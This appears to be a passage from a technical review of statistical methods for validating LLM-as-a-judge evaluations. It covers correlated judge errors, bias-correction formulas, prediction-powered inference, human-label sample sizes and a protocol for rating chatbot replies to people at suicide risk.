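Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 9/4.52, or about two, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.44, or about 2.3. But two of the nine judges couldn't replace the full panel, because their errors are also correlated and they would be worth only about 1.4 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.44 figure comes from RewardBench, a set of paired answers with fixed correct choices. On 1,000 items from MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset discussed earlier, the correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes.

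The two figures are based on different definitions of an error. On RewardBench, an error means picking the wrong answer, while on MNLI it means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. If 52 people choose one label and 48 choose another, nine judges that choose the second label are all counted as making the same error, even though nearly half the people agree with them. On contested questions, the correlation between judges' errors therefore reflects shared minority views as well as shared mistakes.

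But human disagreement doesn't explain most of the correlation. Kohli estimates that the judges' errors on MNLI would have correlated at about 0.06 if the only cause had been that some items divided people more than others. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset.

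The panel got 72.0% of the MNLI items right, and its best member got 71.8%. On the other three datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Finding the best judge requires human labels, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice for a developer who has none. When all nine judges gave the same MNLI label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

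Using different companies' models barely helped, because errors correlated at about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Newer models may differ more from one another, and grading a conversation is a different task from labelling sentence pairs, so a developer should calculate the correlation on its own data.

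LLM judges can agree with one another without closely matching human scores. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three LLM judges scored analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, and the judges' scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The people were closer than their alpha suggests, usually within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Still, by the ceiling formula, an alpha of 0.09 would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.48. The low correlations are therefore partly due to the low reliability of the human scores, but the judges' agreement with one another doesn't show that they had found the right standard.

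Panels of LLMs can also agree with people on most items but miss the rare ones that matter. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had LLMs check test items made of paired sentences. On the English set, a panel of three LLMs agreed with the human majority on 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people. But the LLM panel found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%. On a French set, the three LLMs found faulty pairs about as well as one person.

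### Unanimous panels and minority vetoes

A panel doesn't have to use majority voting. Suppose one run of a judge catches 90% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If three runs made independent mistakes, the possible rules would work like this:

| A reply counts as dangerous if | Dangerous replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs flag it | 73% | 0.01% |
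| At least two runs flag it | 97% | 0.7% |
| At least one run flags it | 99.9% | 14% |

Correlated errors shrink these differences, but the trade-off remains. A developer should choose the rule according to which mistake is worse.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes judges that too often accepted a model's output as valid. Majority voting among 14 judges reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. A regression fitted to human labels reduced it further, to 1.2%, but the labels took about 200 hours of work.

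MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's 21 LLM judges were sending analysts too many false alarms. The team picked a model for each judge separately, softened many of the rubrics, and ran the same judge up to five times on a reply, flagging it only if every run failed it. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the old system raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6%). The new one raised 88, of which 43 were correct (49%).

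Surprisingly, there were more correct flags under the stricter alert rule. The team had also toughened some rubrics to target priority failures, which may explain part of the increase. It also checked the two sets of flags by different methods. Because the team made all the changes together, the results don't show how much the unanimous panels contributed. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, so precision on new cases may be lower.

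What the new system misses matters more for safety. Rohlfs and colleagues tested the judges on 570 invented severe failures, and the judges caught all of them. The student-safety judge caught all 79 of its cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate has a lower limit of 95.4%. By the same calculation, a judge would need to catch about 370 out of 370 to raise that limit to 99%. The test cases were also the easy ones, because the team had dropped anything borderline. Under one of the softened instructions, judges are to pass a reply if the violation is "a judgment call".

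That instruction makes sense for MagicSchool, because these judges only help analysts decide how to improve the product, while a separate system screens students' conversations as they happen. Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimous rule would be wrong for that kind of screening. It would also be a bad default for contested replies about suicide. If two clinicians in five would call a reply dangerous, passing it as a judgment call follows the other three and hides the disagreement.

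### Correcting the count

Often a developer wants to know how common harmful replies are and doesn't need a verdict on each one. The share that a judge flags is a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. To correct it, researchers need the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless replies it passes), both measured against human labels. If θ is the true share of harmful replies, the judge will flag

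p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first part counts harmful replies that the judge catches, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied it to LLM judges and added confidence intervals:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

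Suppose a judge flags 12% of a chatbot's replies as harmful. Measured against one panel of experts, its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.95, so the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 replies, about 93 are harmful, and the judge catches about 75 of them and wrongly flags about 45 others. Measured against another panel, the judge's sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity 0.92, so the corrected rate is 0.04/0.52, or 7.7%.

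Each figure estimates the share of replies that one panel would have called harmful, so neither is a better correction than the other. The formula can't show which panel is right, and the average of the two, 8.5%, wouldn't estimate either panel's judgments. It is more honest to report both rates and describe who was on each panel.

The formula can also give badly wrong estimates when harm is rare. If the first panel's specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall from 9.3% to 6.8%. Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within two percentage points takes expert labels for roughly 450 harmless replies. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers made similar points, with a specificity of 0.968. When it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers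 replaced with zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing but people confirmed 23 defects, which no correction based on the judge's flags could have recovered.

A judge may also be better at spotting one chatbot's mistakes than another's. Suppose 10% of the replies from each of two chatbots are harmful, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.80 for the first chatbot but 0.60 for the second, whose harmful replies sound more polite. The judge will flag 12.5% of the first chatbot's replies and 10.5% of the second's. If the developer corrects both rates using the first chatbot's calibration, the results are 10% and 7.3%, so the second chatbot wrongly appears safer.

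*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Gemma 4 31B judged biology answers from two models. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. In one comparison, sharing a calibration between models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Developers can avoid this by collecting human labels for each model they compare.

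### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a random sample of replies, and researchers subtract the judge's average error on that sample from its average on all the other replies:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled replies − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

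Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 unlabelled replies. In a sample of 500, it flags 13% and the experts flag 9%. The judge's rate is four points too high on the sample, so subtracting four points from 12% gives a corrected rate of 8%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one. Part of the reason is that the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which magnifies random error when the judge is weak. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

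corrected rate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled replies − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 8.5%. Researchers choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight.

The formulas that Chen and colleagues give also show how much a judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed. If the judge's labels correlate with the experts' at r and it has graded a very large number of replies, each expert label is as informative as about 1/(1 − r²) expert labels without the judge. At a correlation of 0.8, 100 expert labels are as informative as about 278, but at 0.45 they are only as informative as 125. Kohli cites a related proof that, if the judge is no more capable than the model under test, no correction can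 cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) used the method to compare two sets of answers to 179 science questions by how many relevant claims they covered. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, estimated an improvement of 10.0 points across all the questions. Experts labelled 22 of them and found an improvement of 24.9 points, but that sample contained too many questions where the judge had scored a large difference. After weighting and correction, the estimate was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The interval is wide partly because experts labelled only two of the 88 questions where the judge had found no difference.

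The judge in that study also passed the alternative annotator test described earlier against all three experts. But the experts' alpha was 0.53 on whether an answer stated a claim, well below the minimum of 0.80 that the researchers had set in advance. The judge was therefore being compared with experts who hadn't agreed on a standard. Prediction-powered inference can't fix that, because it moves the judge's average towards the panel's labels, and a different panel would move it somewhere else.

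### Modelling the graders

Instead of correcting one total, researchers can estimate how each grader behaves. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a Bayesian generalised linear model for this. The model predicts each score from features of the reply and of whoever graded it. A simple version might look like this:

expected score = average + chatbot effect + grader effect + (grader × length) effect

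The chatbot effect measures how good each chatbot is, which is the developer's main question. The grader effect shows whether the LLM judge is harsher or more lenient than people. The last term shows whether the judge rewards long replies more than people do, and researchers could add a similar term for replies by the judge's own model. For verdicts such as "safe" and "harmful", the statistical model predicts the probability of a verdict instead of a score. Because it is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for every effect, so the uncertainty from a small sample is visible.

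This improves on a single agreement figure, since a kappa of 0.5 doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient, likes long answers or makes random mistakes. It could also include an effect for each group of clinicians, to show how much the verdict depends on the panel. But it only finds causes that researchers think to include. It also measures the judge against human graders, so it won't detect a bias they share, such as marking down blunt replies.

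Such models need enough raters from each group. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a separate pattern of mistakes for each rater, and tested this on the news summaries that experts and crowdworkers had scored so differently. With one expert and one crowdworker, the model could barely tell the groups apart. It needed at least two of each, and even two clinicians are too few to represent a profession.

### How many human labels a check needs

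*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition under comparison, and its software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. It also advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with human labels is below 0.2 (a correlation below about 0.45). Even a perfect judge would barely pass on some contested questions, such as the psychiatrists' boundary ratings, where the ceiling on the correlation was about 0.47. In such cases the developer may do better to report the human labels alone.

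Thirty labels are far too few to measure rare harm. If 2% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 30 will contain none 55% of the time. Sampling flagged replies more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for this, helps. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM RJ via Stratified Sampling* (2026) used stratified sampling to check LLM judgments of search results, and needed up to 85% fewer human labels than simple random sampling did. *Metric Match* (2026) uses other LLMs' labels to choose which items people should check. Its estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased, but their expected error is smaller. This method is riskier when LLMs make the same mistakes, because choosing items by their labels may miss the ones that all the models get wrong.

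The number of harmful replies a judge misses is hard to measure even with a good sampling plan. Suppose a judge passes 9,700 of 10,000 replies, and experts check 300 of those at random and find one harmful. The best estimate is that the judge missed about 32 harmful replies, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 180.

Disputed items need more raters as well as more labels. If researchers select items on which three people disagreed and then compare a judge with the same three people, the selection itself makes the people look bad. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that even a human "judge" can seem better than the panel in such a comparison. Its solution requires at least six raters per item, three to identify the disputed items and three others to provide the labels for the comparison.

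In simulations by Omar and colleagues, their test for replacing a human rater with an LLM judge worked about equally well whether each person labelled one item or all of them. It needed more items when each item had few labels or when the only options were yes and no. Omar and colleagues also simulated a bias that the human raters shared with the judge, and they describe such shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

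### What to report

Many studies leave out the details readers need to judge these methods. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 health studies used no experts to check their LLM judge, and the median number of experts was three.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting standard with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the prototyping of the judge, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Some questions cover routine details, such as the model's version and the date of access. Others are more useful for contested topics, such as whose values the criteria embed and whether anyone should measure the concept at all. Other questions cover which prompts the developers tried and when they stopped tuning. This matters because a developer who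 tries 40 prompts and reports the best one will overstate the judge's agreement with people unless the final test uses new labels.

Completing the cards doesn't make a judge valid, and 45 questions are a lot for a small team. For a contested question, the most important entries are probably the judge model, the date, who the human raters were, how often they disagreed, and the raw counts of missed and false flags.

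### A protocol for one contested evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot replies unsafely to people who may be at risk of suicide. The following steps combine the remedies above with the earlier findings about experts.

1. Choose the decision and the panel. Write down what the result will decide, such as whether to release a new model, and how many missed dangerous replies would be too many. Recruit at least six clinicians with different training and outlooks. If people who have had suicidal thoughts also rate the replies, keep their labels separate so that a difference between the groups stays visible.

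2. Collect principles before anyone sees a reply. Ask each clinician to write down what a safe reply must do, what matters most when two principles conflict, and whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. Keep the original answers even if the clinicians revise them later.

3. Collect labels for particular cases. Show whole conversations in a different random order to each clinician, and repeat some of them to measure consistency. All six clinicians could rate the same 100 conversations, with three of them rating each of another 300. That makes 250 ratings per clinician, or about eight hours' work at two minutes each. Include extra conversations that the judge flagged, and record how likely each one was to enter the sample so that the results can be weighted.

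4. Record every defensible verdict. Let clinicians tick all the labels they consider reasonable, which gives the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, and then ask which one they would choose if they had to act.

5. Compare the principles with the labels. Return clear conflicts to the clinician, who can change the principle, the label or neither. Clinicians can also discuss their disagreements, as the LMCA raters did, but should change a rating only because of a point about the case. If two camps remain, write two versions of the rubric instead of one vague compromise.

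6. Tune the judge on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Start with a single rubric, and split it only where separate items improve agreement with the clinicians or expose a policy choice. If several judges vote, calculate how many effective votes they provide.

7. Test the judge by subgroup. Compare its missed and false flags for each chatbot, language and age group, for direct and indirect signs of risk, and for each camp of clinicians. Languages need particular care. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that used an LLM judge in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and treated its preferences as correct without testing them. Repeat the test whenever the judge model changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade cut the pass rate on factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although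 the products hadn't become less accurate.

8. Correct the overall rate separately for each camp. Use prediction-powered inference with labels from the chatbot under test, and publish both rates with their intervals. If the release decision is the same under both, the developer can make it without settling the dispute. If the decision differs, someone with responsibility for the product has to choose a standard and explain why.

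9. Send disputed cases to people. These include replies on which the two rubrics give different verdicts, repeated runs of the judge disagree, or clinicians have accepted both labels in similar cases. If that covers 6% of 10,000 replies, reviewers would need about 20 hours at two minutes each. They should give their own verdict before they see the judge's. They also need a random sample of the replies that every judge passed, because a shared blind spot produces no disagreement to flag.
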